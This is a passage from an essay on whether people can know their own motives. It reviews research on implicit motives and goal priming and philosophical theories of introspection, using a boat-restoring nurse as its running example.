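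They were more pessimistic about motives, and wrote that people's reasons for what they do may often not be available directly, or at all. Practice makes this worse, because steps repeated often enough become automatic and stop passing through short-term memory. By these standards, "What is it for?" was a very poor question for the nurse's colleague to ask, because it requires the nurse to explain herself, covers ten years of evenings, and concerns work that she now does partly by habit.

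In one of their examples, an experiment by Ragnar Rommetveit and Steinar Kvale, children saw patterns that signalled whether they would win on a wheel of fortune. One boy had learned to predict his wins, but when the experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the others, he accurately said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave a wrong description.

### Motives in stories and motives on questionnaires

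David McClelland, an American psychologist, spent decades studying broader motives than these experiments tested, such as what people want from life in general, and concluded that people are poor judges of their own. In 1989 he, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger distinguished implicit motives from self-attributed ones, a distinction researchers still use. An implicit motive is a lasting motivational tendency that psychologists measure indirectly, usually from the stories a person writes about pictures. A self-attributed motive is one that people ascribe to themselves on a questionnaire. As Thrash and Elliot (2002) describe the theory, both types energize and direct behavior, but they are independent of each other.

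Most of the research concerns three implicit motives. People with a strong achievement motive get satisfaction from mastering difficult tasks. Those with a strong affiliation motive get it from close, friendly relationships, and those with a strong power motive get it from having an impact on other people.

*Implicit Motives and Men's Perceived Constraint in Fatherhood* describes a typical story test, in which participants don't have to say anything about themselves. They saw six pictures for ten seconds each, among them a boxer, a ship's captain, and two women in a laboratory, and had four minutes to write a story about each one. The researchers then counted themes, scoring affiliation whenever a character expressed warmth towards someone, was sad about a separation or did something companionable, and power whenever a character showed a concern with influencing others. A story in which the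 captain talks a frightened passenger into staying on board would count towards power, and one in which he misses his daughter would count towards affiliation.

The scoring rules come from experiments. Schultheiss and Köllner (2021) explain in *Implicit Motives* that researchers aroused a motive in one group of people but not in another, then looked for themes that distinguished the two groups' stories. To arouse the power motive, for instance, they played charismatic speeches to one group and dull travel reports to the other. To study the wish for intimacy, they collected stories from people who had just joined a fraternity or sorority. Themes that became more common after such experiences went into the scoring manual. If a person's stories contain many of these themes even when the motive has not been aroused, researchers infer that the motive is strong in that person all the time.

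The scores predict some things people do. According to Schultheiss and Köllner, people with high achievement scores often do well running their own businesses, provided they have full control and can see how they are doing. They do worse in managerial jobs, where they must delegate and compromise. People with high affiliation scores do well at tasks that require cooperation, and turn to others when under stress. People with high power scores tend to rise to the top of large companies. Some of these patterns depend on the setting. Affiliation used to look like a handicap in managers, but more recent studies suggest managers now need it, presumably because their work has become more sociable.

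The motives people report on questionnaires, called self-attributed motives, predict different behavior from the implicit motives found in the stories they tell. In *Implicit and self-attributed motives to achieve*, Brunstein and Maier (2005) gave students a task that demanded concentration. The implicit motive to achieve was mainly related to how hard they worked, and the self-attributed motive to whether they chose to continue. Self-attributed motives also match the goals that people consciously adopt. *Enhancing Congruence between Implicit Motives and Explicit Goal Commitments* (Roch, Rösch and Schultheiss, 2017) cites a study of more than 300 people whose personal goals matched the motives they reported on questionnaires, but not the motives in their stories.

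Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined 56 samples with 6,151 people to see how closely the two measures agree. The overall correlation was 0.13. It was 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation, and 0.04 for power, and the figure for power was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A person's questionnaire score for power would therefore tell you almost nothing about her story score. Squaring the overall correlation shows that the two measures share less than 2% of their variation. HuMAN-Lab's *New meta-analysis*, a note from the laboratory that did the work, points out that even this may be too high, because researchers might have been more willing to publish studies that found a connection.

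### How much the stories can be trusted

These figures show that people lack insight into their motives only if the stories measure those motives, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. A person's score on one picture is often a poor guide to her score on the next, so story tests tend to have low internal consistency, the usual check on whether the parts of a test measure the same thing. Gruber and Kreuzpointner (2013), in *Measuring the Reliability of Picture Story Exercises like the TAT*, argue that researchers have been calculating it wrongly. The usual method treats each picture as a test question and checks whether scores on the different pictures agree. They propose adding up each type of theme across all the pictures and checking whether the totals for the different types agree, which generally gives higher values.

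Scores are fairly stable over time. *Enhancing Congruence* describes their stability as moderate to high over periods of up to several months. *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives* reports correlations of 0.41 to 0.85 between repeated tests for newer indirect measures, and treats the story tests as comparably stable. The lower end of that range would be poor for a test used to advise individuals.

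Unreliable tests could hide a modest amount of insight, but probably not enough for people to report these motives accurately. The highest correlation two tests can be expected to show is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If story tests had a reliability of 0.5 and questionnaires 0.8, people with perfect insight would still produce a correlation of about 0.63. For that correlation to fall to 0.13, the story tests would need a reliability of about 0.02, and they would then predict almost nothing.

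A more serious problem is that people write freely in one test and tick boxes in the other, and this difference alone might keep the correlation down. Köllner and Schultheiss compare their result with research on impulsivity, where questionnaires and laboratory tasks correlate at only about 0.10. They take this as a benchmark for two measures that are independent in practice, but it could equally mean that questionnaires seldom agree with any other kind of test, whatever the subject. Researchers also gave 202 students three different tests of implicit motives and found little or no correlation among them. If indirect tests of the same motive disagree with each other, a questionnaire's disagreement with one of them is weak evidence that the questionnaire is wrong.

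So the argument for implicit motives has to rest mainly on what the scores predict, including how people feel as they pursue their goals. A man whose stories are full of friendship, but whose main goal is promotion, should get little pleasure from each step towards it, and his work takes up evenings he could have spent with friends. Roch and colleagues review studies in which progress towards a goal goes with better mood when the goal suits a person's implicit motives, but has little relation to mood when it doesn't. People who pursue unsuitable goals also report more symptoms of depression. Most of these studies observed people without changing their goals, so something else about the people with unsuitable goals might explain their low mood.

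Roch and colleagues therefore ran a trial with 74 students in Germany. One group learned how well their goals fitted the motives in their stories, a second group also did exercises to improve the fit, and a third group received neither until the study was over. Six weeks after the sessions, the goals of students in the first two groups fitted their power and achievement motives better, most consistently in the group that did the exercises. Their symptoms of depression fell slightly, though not by enough to rule out chance, and the better fit did not explain the fall. Their happiness and satisfaction with life did not change. The trial was small and gives only weak support to the idea that people would be happier if they knew their story scores.

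A weak correlation between story and questionnaire scores also doesn't show that anyone's explanation of a particular action is false. The scores measure how strong a person's tendency is compared with other people's. A woman with a low achievement score may still be right when she says she spent last Tuesday evening on a difficult joint because she wanted to master it.

### Goals set off by a word puzzle

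In 2001, the American social psychologist John Bargh and his colleagues made the bolder claim that words or other cues can trigger a goal, which people then pursue without knowing that anything triggered it. If this were common, people would often be unable to report why they were trying to do something, however carefully they paid attention.

In the first of their experiments, 78 people solved a word-search puzzle. For some, it contained words such as "win", "succeed" and "strive", and for the rest it contained words such as "carpet" and "river". Everyone then looked for words in three more puzzles. Those who had seen the achievement words found significantly more, and Bargh and his colleagues concluded that seeing the achievement words had activated a goal of performing well.

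In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (2013), Harris, Coburn and colleagues repeated this as closely as they could. Participants drew sealed puzzles from a box, so that the experimenter could not know who had seen which words and encourage them accordingly. The 48 people who saw the achievement words found an average of 17.8 hidden words out of 30, and the 50 who saw neutral words found 19.4. The difference was small enough to be chance, and it was in the opposite direction to the original result. Bargh and his colleagues had reported a stronger effect after a five-minute delay, so Harris and colleagues tested the delay with 66 more people and again found no effect. They did not attempt the later experiments in the 2001 paper. FORRT's *The automated will*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the original work.

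Other well-known findings of this kind have also come into doubt. In 1996 Bargh and two colleagues reported that students walked more slowly after unscrambling sentences with words related to old age. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a post on a blog that re-examines published psychology, points out that each of the two original studies had only 30 participants and that their effects were implausibly large. In 1998 a team that tried to replicate the finding got an effect about a quarter the size of the larger original one, and even that could have been chance. A better-known replication attempt failed in 2012.

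Even so, the average published study finds an effect. In *Priming Behavior*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) combined 351 studies of whether such cues change what people do. They found an average difference of 0.37 standard deviations between people who received the cue and people who received a neutral one. They call this effect moderate, and it remained after several corrections for unpublished failures. They also found signs that goals were involved. A cue that named a behavior, such as achieving, had less effect if the researchers had made that behavior seem less valuable, while a cue such as a picture of money had the same effect either way. Defenders of the research put the average effect of achievement cues at 0.44 in *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship*.

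Critics reply that an average can't show that the effect is reliable. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) objects that Dai and colleagues did not report how much the results of new studies should vary. If the true effects average 0.37 but differ between studies with a standard deviation of 0.4, the true effects in new studies should range from about −0.4 to 1.2, and in some of them the cue would make people do worse. The post argues that the actual estimates also imply a range that includes negative effects. It cites Dai and colleagues' own evidence that smaller studies report larger effects, which is what happens when small studies that find nothing go unpublished. In their summary of earlier reviews, Dai and colleagues note that money cues had significant effects in published and unpublished studies but not in preregistered ones, where researchers had committed to an analysis plan in advance.

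Studies outside the laboratory do not settle the dispute. In the best-known one, which involved 80 employees, those who saw a photograph of a woman winning a race performed better at work. Replication Index's *Gary Latham* (2026) calculates that the true effect could plausibly be anything from negligible to very large. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* argues that such studies are too small and that only the successful ones tend to be published. Some cues may well affect some people, but nobody has yet shown when they will.

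When experimenters asked about the words in the puzzles, participants generally denied that the words had influenced them, and psychologists used to count these denials as failures of self-knowledge. If the words had no effect, as Replication Index argues was often the case, the participants were right and the experimenters were wrong. This possibility should also make us slightly more cautious about older findings in which a participant's denial counts as a mistake only because a small experiment found an effect.

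Even if the effect were reliable, we would learn less from it about unstated aims than it first seems. The people in Bargh's first experiment knew they were trying to find words. At most, they didn't know what had made them try a little harder for ten minutes. This is more like not noticing that position affected which stockings you chose than like working for a decade towards something you can't name.

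### The plank and the boat

Last night the nurse rejected one oak plank and cut another. If her colleague had asked her why straight away, she could probably have told him that the first had a knot near the edge and that she cared more about strength than about saving wood. She had both planks in front of her and was comparing them on features she can name, much as Morris and colleagues' participants did with homes. Her account of how she combined those features would be less reliable. If she now judges planks by habit, running her hand over each one once, she may know only that the first plank was wrong.

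She can also report the goals she has consciously set herself, such as finishing the hull by spring, because she had to think of them to adopt them. Her account of why she bought the boat is less reliable.

The nurse is probably least able to report what makes the work rewarding. Planking a hull is difficult, she does it on her own terms, and a bad joint shows at once. People with a strong achievement motive are supposed to like these conditions, so such a motive could have kept her working on the boat for ten years without her ever having chosen it as a purpose. The evidence that people misjudge such motives is much weaker than the evidence that they can report how they chose a home. But if the claim is even roughly right, she could answer every question about last night's plank correctly and still have to guess when her colleague asks why she is building the boat.

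## How could anyone know their own motives?

If the nurse has to guess why she is working on the boat, she is in much the same position as her colleague. But she doesn't seem to guess when she says that she is tired or that she thinks it will rain. Philosophers have several theories of how people know such things about themselves, and they disagree about whether she could learn why she works on the boat in the same way.

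### A monitor in the mind

John Locke suggested in 1690 that people have an "internal Sense" with which they perceive what goes on in their own minds. Modern versions of the theory replace this sense with a simple mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a model that Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed in 2003, in which a person who wants something has a representation of it in a "desire box". The box stands for the role desires play in the mind, not a place in the brain. A monitoring mechanism copies the representation, attaches "I desire that" and stores the result as a belief. If the nurse wants the hull finished by spring, she comes to believe that she wants this.

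The desire and the belief about it are separate, so the mechanism can fail, just as eyesight can. Nichols and Stich think it works poorly in people with schizophrenia, who sometimes fail to recognise their actions as their own but can still reason well about minds in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), Sydney Shoemaker objected that if the theory were true, a perfectly rational person could lack the mechanism altogether. She might have to infer that she was in pain from seeing herself take aspirin. Shoemaker argued that no rational person could be like this. Amy Kind replied that he had shown, at most, that rational people must be able to know their own minds, and that they might still use such a mechanism to do so.

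Even a perfect monitor would be of limited use for finding motives. Through it, the nurse could learn that she wants exercise, wants to be out of the house and wants to do something for her grandfather's sake. She still wouldn't know which of these desires has kept her in the shed, because the monitor copies desires without recording their effects. It also copies only her current desires. Alvin Goldman, who defends a different version of inner sense, doubted that copying could even reveal how strong a desire is.

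Hidden motives are another problem for the idea of a monitor. If the nurse has a standing wish to avoid her home, the monitor should copy that wish along with the others. A defender can say that something blocks the copying, but would then need to explain why it blocks this wish and not her wish to finish the hull.

### Interpreting oneself

Some philosophers think there is no such monitor. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, Carruthers (2011) argues that people have a single "mindreading" faculty, which they use on themselves as well as on others. It works only from what the senses and the imagination supply. The nurse has more of this material about herself than her colleague does, since only she can hear her inner speech and see her mental images. But a sentence in her head is not a desire. "I must get back to the boat" could express eagerness, duty or a wish to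 leave the dinner table, and she has to interpret it much as her colleague would if she said it aloud.

Carruthers thinks people don't notice that they are interpreting themselves because the mental faculty that does the interpreting relies on two shortcuts. One is the assumption that anyone who thinks she is in a mental state is in it, and the other is the assumption that anyone who thinks she isn't in it is not. We stay alert to the possibility that other people are lying or hiding something, but the shortcuts leave no room for such doubts about ourselves, so we accept the first plausible interpretation.

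Carruthers's main example comes from experiments in which students write an essay in favour of higher tuition fees, which they oppose. Experimenters lead some students to feel they chose freely to write it, and others to feel they had little choice. Only those who felt free then report weaker opposition to the fees, or even support, although their arguments are typically no better than the others'. He thinks they feel bad about having freely argued for something harmful, and pick the answer that makes them feel better. If they could see their real opinion directly, they would know they were lying, which ought to make them feel worse. When experimenters first ask how important the issue is, students will call it unimportant and then report the same opposition as before.

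Alternatively, the students may really change their minds. Carruthers replies that their opinions don't change unless someone asks about them, and that a question could not plausibly produce a new belief. The second claim is weak, because a question can prompt people to make up their minds again. Some philosophers think this normally happens when someone asks us what we believe.

Carruthers is more sceptical than Nisbett and Wilson, who thought that people know their attitudes with near certainty and go wrong only about the causes. (Wilson conceded in 2002 that people also have privileged access to conscious causes.) If a shopper says she chose her stockings because she thought they were the softest, Carruthers's view is that she may be wrong about whether she ever thought so, as well as about whether that explains her choice.

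Carruthers's theory predicts that people will misread themselves in the same ways as they misread others, especially when a plausible interpretation is false. Morris and colleagues found that people described their own choices better than observers did, which may seem to conflict with the theory. But Carruthers can reply that the choosers had inner speech and imagery to go on that the observers lacked.

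A commenter on Carruthers's essay raised a deeper objection. To learn that saying "fees should not rise" in your head is a sign of believing it, you would seem to need some other way of checking what you believe. Carruthers could reply that people may learn from others that what someone says usually matches what they think, and then apply this to themselves.

Self-interpretation, unlike the monitor, works the same way for motives as for everything else. The nurse can notice that she hums on the drive to the shed, that she stays on after finishing a job, and that she thinks of her grandfather whenever she picks up a plane. She can use all of this as evidence about why she goes, just as a friend would. But this means that a friend who judges people better might be right about her motives when she is wrong.

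### Looking at the boat instead

Gareth Evans, an English philosopher, pointed out in 1982 that people often answer questions about their minds without examining their minds. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about world politics. Philosophers call this transparency, because you look through your belief to what it is about.

In *Knowing What I Want*, Byrne turns this into a rule: if something is the case, believe that you believe it. You can apply the rule to rain only if you already believe it is raining, so your conclusion that you believe it will be true even if the rain has stopped. The rule therefore works even though the fact that it is raining doesn't show that anyone believes it. It works only for your own beliefs, because your colleague may not believe it is raining when you do.

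Byrne then looks for a similar rule for desires. He first tries "if something is the best option, believe that you want to do it", but finds two problems. Someone choosing between a sushi bar and an Indian restaurant may want to go to both, though only one can be best. And you may not want to have dinner with a tedious companion, even if going is the best option because refusing would offend him. So Byrne replaces "best" with "desirable", in the sense of pleasant or excellent. To find out whether she wants to work on the boat tonight, the nurse should think about the boat and the evening ahead, and ask whether working on it would be a good way to spend the time.

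Byrne acknowledges that this rule can fail. He describes lying miserably on a sofa, knowing that a bike ride by the river would be enjoyable and would cheer him up, but not wanting to go. He doesn't mistakenly conclude that he wants to go, because he can tell that he intends to stay, even though there is nothing to be said for staying. He reasons that if he wanted to go, he would be going. Byrne thinks the rule is still good, because people mostly want what they think desirable. But when he doesn't want what he judges desirable, he works out what he wants from what he is going to do, which is close to what an observer would do.

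*Knowing Our Desires*, a paper on Byrne's view and a similar one by Jordi Fernández, argues that such cases are common and go in both directions. A person may think exercise valuable and know that she doesn't want to do any. She may also want another drink and think it a bad idea. An earlier version of Byrne's account allowed for the drink by counting an option as desirable if there was anything to be said for it. But burning your family photographs on a cold night would keep you warm, and you still don't want to do it. In *Knowing What I Want*, Byrne requires the option to be desirable on the whole. This avoids the wrong result about the photographs, but it again leaves unexplained how someone could know that she wants a drink she thinks is a bad idea.

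The paper suggests that we learn our desires from how attractive things look to us, instead of from what we judge desirable. If your dentist tells you that flossing is desirable, you may believe it without flossing ever looking attractive, whereas a drink can look attractive even while you judge that you shouldn't have it. This is an improvement, but the paper finds two faults with it. First, how attractive something looks seems to match how much we like it more closely than how much we are moved to get it, and we can have one without the other. Second, if children learned their desires from how good things look, they should expect everyone else to want the same things. But at about two and a half, children understand that people want different things, before they understand that people can have different beliefs. The paper concludes that people who want to know their desires have to pay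 some attention to themselves, particularly to a felt push or pull.

The nurse could be wrong about what she wants in two ways. She might sincerely judge that restoring old boats is worthwhile, without noticing that she stopped wanting to do it two winters ago. Or she might feel drawn to the shed every evening but see nothing good in going. If she then asked herself whether the work was desirable, she would wrongly conclude that she didn't want to do it, and she still wouldn't know why she goes.

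### Can she trust what she feels?

Even if she attends to the pull, she may misdescribe it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people are often wrong about their current conscious experience, which most philosophers had thought people knew best. Many people believe they see a large area clearly at any moment, for example, but on his view they experience clarity only in a small, moving region one or two degrees across. People also disagree about whether they constantly feel their shoes on their feet. Training hasn't settled such questions. The early German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt reportedly didn't trust observers with fewer than 50,000 practice trials, yet psychologists of his time never agreed about the structure of emotion.

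Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Russell Hurlburt studied one woman who carried a beeper and noted what she was thinking and feeling whenever it sounded. They sometimes disagreed about the meaning and accuracy of her reports. After long discussion, Hurlburt was still optimistic about introspection and Schwitzgebel was still sceptical.

Some philosophers reply that a person can be directly acquainted with a feeling. They accept that people make mistakes, as in the story of a blindfolded student who expects a cigarette burn and screams when someone touches him with an icicle. But they can say that the student misclassified his sensation in a panic. If he attended to it carefully and thought only "I am feeling *this*", the sensation would be part of the thought, and he could hardly be wrong.

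A better reply is that researchers can sometimes check reports against other evidence. In a 1978 study, people judged whether pairs of letters were in alphabetical order and then described how they did it. Some said they had run through the letters in between, and the more letters they reported, the longer they took to answer. When people said the answer had just come to them, they answered quickly however far apart the letters were. So people can report at least some of their conscious thoughts accurately. But reciting the alphabet is easier to describe than an emotion, and Schwitzgebel's doubts are strongest where nobody has found a similar check.

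Even if the argument from acquaintance succeeded, it would not help the nurse much. She could be certain that she has *this* feeling when she closes the shed door and still not know whether it is pleasure at seeing the boat or relief at being away from home, since the two might feel much alike. To learn her motive, she has to classify the feeling and find out what causes it, and she can be wrong about both.

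### Deciding and doing

Richard Moran, another American philosopher, draws a different lesson from Evans. He thinks that when someone asks what you believe or intend, you normally make up your mind instead of detecting what was already there. You consider the reasons and reach a verdict. Because you are rational, your verdict settles what you believe, so you can say what it is without studying yourself. Moran would say you are alienated from an attitude if you can discover it only from evidence, as a patient might learn in therapy what she believes about her father.

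The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke describes how this can go wrong. An academic judges, for excellent reasons, that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country, but her hiring decisions show that she doesn't believe it. Nishi Shah and David Velleman also argue that thinking a matter over to find out what you already believed may change the answer. Golob defends Moran in *Self-Knowledge, Transparency and Self-Authorship*, arguing that you can't sincerely call something your belief unless it now looks true to you, so you can't report a belief without taking a view of the facts.

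This is a reasonable defence for beliefs, but it doesn't work for motives. The nurse can say that she has been avoiding her home without thinking this is a good reason to restore a boat. A decision she makes tonight also can't settle what moved her last winter. If she now finds excellent reasons to continue, she may go on because of them, and they will be her motives from then on. Victoria McGeer aptly compares this kind of self-knowledge to a driver's knowledge of where the car is going, which a passenger lacks, but the driver can still be wrong about why she set out.

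Keeling, whose explanation of confabulation came up earlier, thinks that transparency does reach people's reasons. *Knowing Our Reasons* (Keeling 2018) gives the example of someone who believes that the weekend will be sunny. To find out why she believes it, this person considers what supports the belief, and finds that the clouds look fine. Keeling argues that anyone who has a reason of this sort must be in a position to know it, and that the same is true of reasons for acting. Her claim about action covers only the reasons for which people act, so a desire that moves someone who doesn't treat it as a reason would not be a counterexample. Still, the method works best when the person can think of only one good reason. If the nurse asks herself what would justify her evenings in the shed, she will think of exercise, craftsmanship and an heirloom for her niece, whether or not any of them ever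 moved her.

Anscombe thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, illustrates this with an example adapted from Jean-Paul Sartre. Someone sees you fiddling with your cigarettes and asks why. You reply at once that you are counting them, although you had been thinking about the cigarettes, not yourself. On Roessler's account, you don't need evidence for this answer because you are expressing the intention you are acting on.

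Mistakes here are therefore unusual because they lie in the action, not in the person's knowledge of what she intends. Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, he wouldn't correct his mistake by changing the list, whereas if the detective's record doesn't match the shopping, the record is wrong. The nurse's knowledge of her intentions is like the list. If she says she is fitting a plank but has picked up the wrong one, she has made a mistake in her work and still knows what she meant to do.

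Knowledge of this kind can include distant aims. The nurse can say, without watching herself, that she is cutting a plank to replace one that split, and that she is replacing it to make the hull sound. If she intended to sail to Norway, she could say that too. But this knowledge covers only her intentions, so it would leave out a motive such as gratitude to her grandfather. And if she has no idea that she is staying out of the house, she isn't doing so intentionally in Anscombe's sense, even if staying out of it is the main reason she goes to the shed.

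### Believing that it is raining

Many of these theories start from very simple examples, which may be why they have trouble with motives. Cassam (2015) calls knowing that you believe you are wearing socks an example of "trivial self-knowledge". He contrasts this with substantial self-knowledge, which includes knowledge of your character and emotions. *Self-Knowledge for Humans*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, adds knowledge of your deepest values. We presume that people are right about trivial self-knowledge, which is easy to get. Substantial self-knowledge is harder to get and matters more to most people, and Cassam thinks they usually have to infer it from evidence.

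The nurse's claim "I restore the boat for my grandfather's sake" is very different from "I believe it is raining". You can settle what you believe about the rain by looking out of the window, but the nurse can't settle what moves her by looking at something in the same way. Her claim also covers ten years and is about causes. Few philosophers who think people have special access to their own minds base their case on knowledge of causes.

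Cassam also complains that philosophers have written about an ideally rational being whose beliefs and desires are as they should be. If the nurse were such a being, she would want whatever she judged desirable, and Byrne's rule would never mislead her. Byrne recognises that some desires are harder to know than others. He imagines an office worker, Jim, who says he wants a cup of tea. Nobody would normally question this, and Jim soon shows he was right by drinking the tea and looking satisfied. It would be less strange to question whether he really wants to run the company or stay single for ever, and he couldn't show as quickly that he was right.

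*Distinctive substantial self-knowledge and the possibility of self-improvement* (2023) argues that people can often know substantial things about themselves, such as that they want a second child, in the same special way they know trivial things, without needing evidence. That may be true, but a woman who knows in this way that she wants a second child may still have to work out why.

Akeel Bilgrami, one of the few philosophers to claim that people have special knowledge of what causes their actions, argues that we can hold people responsible only if they know the beliefs and desires that make sense of what they do. Since we are sometimes right to hold people responsible, they must sometimes know. This leaves open how often they know. It is also doubtful that responsibility requires such knowledge, because the nurse's husband could reasonably blame her for avoiding him even if she had never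 noticed that she was doing it.

Self-interpretation therefore seems the best account of how she could learn her motive, even if Carruthers is wrong about how people know their everyday beliefs. The other theories may still be right about much of what she knows. She could know by transparency that she thinks the hull is sound, and know without observation that she is cutting a plank.

### Knowing an aim without having words for it

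When the nurse can't say what the boat is for, she may not know her aim, or she may know it but be unable to describe it. Either could happen if people have an inner monitor. The monitor copies representations that need not be in words, so she could be well aware of an aim that she has never learned to describe. But if the monitor had failed to copy the aim, she couldn't say what it was because she wouldn't know it.

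Carruthers's theory makes ignorance more likely, because inner speech is one of the main things that people interpret. If the nurse has never said to herself that she is doing this for her grandfather, she has less evidence of her motive. She may still work it out from other evidence, such as the fact that she pictures his hands whenever she planes a board. But she could then presumably say, at least roughly, what she had concluded. So on this theory, someone who has no words at all for an aim has probably not identified it.

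Byrne's method requires her to judge that something is desirable, but she may be able to do that without describing it. She can look along the planking, think that *this* is worth getting right, and conclude that she wants it. If she can't pick out anything as desirable, even by pointing, she can't use the method to learn what she wants.

On Moran's view, she may be silent because she hasn't made up her mind, in which case she has no settled aim to be ignorant of. That would not explain her silence if she is avoiding her home, because making up her mind would not reveal that motive.

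Anscombe's approach best supports the idea that the nurse lacks only a description. Roessler says that reflection is often just a matter of putting an intention into words, but that this can be hard when the intention grew out of habit and the person has only a vague sense of it. He cites the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thinks that people always have some sense of what they are doing, "however dim, inarticulate or subliminal". Roessler adds that people may fail to express an intention because they would rather not think about it. If this is the nurse's difficulty, once she finds the words she should be able to answer as readily as the man who says he is counting his cigarettes. But if she has to go back over ten years of evenings and compare possible explanations, she is finding out something she didn't know.

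## Is an unspoken value a real goal?

The nurse must have an aim in order to be unaware of it or unable to put it into words. Suppose she cares about sound workmanship but has never said so, even to herself. Some philosophers and psychologists would say her brain stores this value somewhere she can't easily get at it. Others would say she has the value because of how she lives, regardless of what her brain stores. The psychologist Nick Chater thinks people make up their preferences as they go along, and the philosopher Charles Taylor thinks people partly shape their values by putting them into words.

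### A value stored in the brain

Timothy Wilson came to believe that people have an "adaptive unconscious", a set of mental processes that assess situations, set goals and start actions without their noticing. Hubacher Haerle discusses one of Wilson's examples, in which an imaginary customer who usually orders a burger asks for a chicken sandwich. She says that it tastes good and is a little healthier, and she did think this before ordering. But she doesn't know that the thought was prompted by meeting someone very overweight earlier that day, which made her more concerned about her own weight. Real experiments with such passing cues have had mixed results, but the example shows how a concern could affect what someone does when she isn't thinking about where it came from.

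Arpaly and Schroeder are more exact about what the brain might store. Their book *In Praise of Desire* argues that an intrinsic desire, a desire for something for its own sake, is a state of the brain. It commonly causes impulses to act and also affects feelings, attention and learning, but a person could have the desire without the impulses. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Arpaly and Schroeder think people desire whatever their reward system treats as a reward. In humans and many other animals, this system depends on dopamine.

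If the nurse's reward system treats a tight joint as a reward, she should notice good joints on other people's boats, quickly learn what produces them, and feel pleased when she makes one, even if she has no word for what she likes. The theory explains why these reactions go together and why they might all return after a long absence. If she became depressed and stayed away from the shed for a winter, a desire that lasted through the depression would explain why she returned to careful joinery in the spring instead of taking up chess.

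Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, describe a similar case. Barak has become so depressed that he no longer makes an effort with his partner Abby, reacts to her good or bad news, or considers her needs when making decisions. He still sincerely says that he values their relationship. Someone who thinks values are stored can believe him, because the stored state may have survived without its usual effects.

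But the nurse, unlike Barak, can't say what she values. If she stopped visiting the shed and still couldn't describe her aim, nobody would have evidence that she had kept it, at least until she started again. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses stored states to explain unspoken values. A brain scan could help only if researchers knew what to look for, and philosophers who accept the reward theory still disagree about whether a desire depends on the reward the brain receives or the reward it expects. *Three Faces of Desire*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of an earlier book by Schroeder, criticizes him for concentrating on the parts of the science that he thinks support him.

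Even if researchers found the right state, they might not know what it was a desire for. The nurse's reward system could respond to a tight joint because she values good workmanship, because it reminds her of her grandfather, or because she likes getting something right after a day on the ward. They could find out which only by seeing what else the system responded to.

### A value as a way of living

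The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks we can say what people value without knowing what is stored in their brains. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), he argues that to have an attitude is "to live a certain way". For example, someone who values her marriage willingly spends time working through tensions, would compromise her career for it, and is alarmed if her spouse seems to be losing interest. She is also disposed to say that she values it, but that is only one disposition among many.

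A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain conditions. Sugar is soluble even while dry, and in the same way the nurse can value workmanship while she is asleep. If she values it, she will wince at a gap someone has packed with filler, redo a joint that nobody will see, and lose patience with a colleague's sloppy bandage. If enough of this is true of her, then on Schwitzgebel's view she values workmanship, even though she lacks one of the usual dispositions, the tendency to say so.

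People don't typically put some of their attitudes into words. Schwitzgebel imagines a man who believes he is God's gift to women. The man may never say this to himself, and he may be an atheist. But he carries himself with sexual arrogance, expects women to welcome his advances, and quickly forgets or explains away the times they don't. The example supports the view that an attitude can be real even if its owner wouldn't put it into words.

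Schwitzgebel uses two imagined cases to argue that the pattern matters more than whatever produces it. In the first, aliens trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum. They make plans to get molybdenum, feel pleased when they succeed, and praise others who make the same trade. We would naturally say that they value molybdenum more than gold, even though we would know nothing about how their minds worked. In the second, a scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" in Andi's brain. But Andi would guess that newborn giraffes are at most three feet tall, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper corrected her. It would be odd to insist that she believes the sentence just because it is stored in her brain.

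Daniel Dennett held a related view. According to Jahn and Beck, he thought we should credit people with whichever beliefs and preferences best predict the general trends in their behavior. Schwitzgebel counts feelings and thoughts as well as behavior, so the nurse's wince would be part of her valuing workmanship even if nobody could see it.

The main objection to this view is that it doesn't explain much. If valuing workmanship is this pattern, then saying that the nurse redid a joint because she values workmanship only identifies what she did as part of the pattern. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that stored representations can explain psychological findings that dispositions can't. In Jahn and Beck's example, a teacher sincerely says that boys and girls are equally good at maths but keeps overestimating the boys. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say that she has two conflicting beliefs,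 one guiding what she says and the other how she treats her pupils. Schwitzgebel would say that she partly believes in equality and partly doesn't, which is accurate but doesn't explain why she is divided. However, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation is better only if she has two such beliefs and separate mental systems that use them, which Schwitzgebel doubts.

There is also no exact number of dispositions a person needs. Jahn and Beck say only that she must have them "to a sufficient degree", and they think that on this kind of account Barak stops valuing his relationship once he is severely depressed. Schwitzgebel's version can be more lenient, because he allows that someone may fail to act on a disposition when conditions aren't normal, such as when she is asleep or in a foul mood. Depression might also count as an excuse, but if it lasts for years, it becomes hard to say in what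 sense Barak still lives that way.

### Making up preferences

Chater would reject both accounts. In an extract from his book *The Mind Is Flat*, he writes that nobody has ever been guided by inner beliefs or desires. His example is Tolstoy's Anna Karenina. Readers can immediately answer questions about why she jumped under the train, although there are no facts about her beyond what Tolstoy wrote. A real Anna who survived could have answered just as quickly, perhaps by inventing her motives in the same way. Chater himself can cite carbon emissions, traffic and parking when asked why he took the train to London.

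This argument shows that a quick answer is poor evidence of a motive, but not that the motive doesn't exist. Unless Tolstoy's novel settles it, there is no fact about what Anna would have done if the train had been cancelled. But somebody could test the nurse's motive by locking her shed and seeing what she does.

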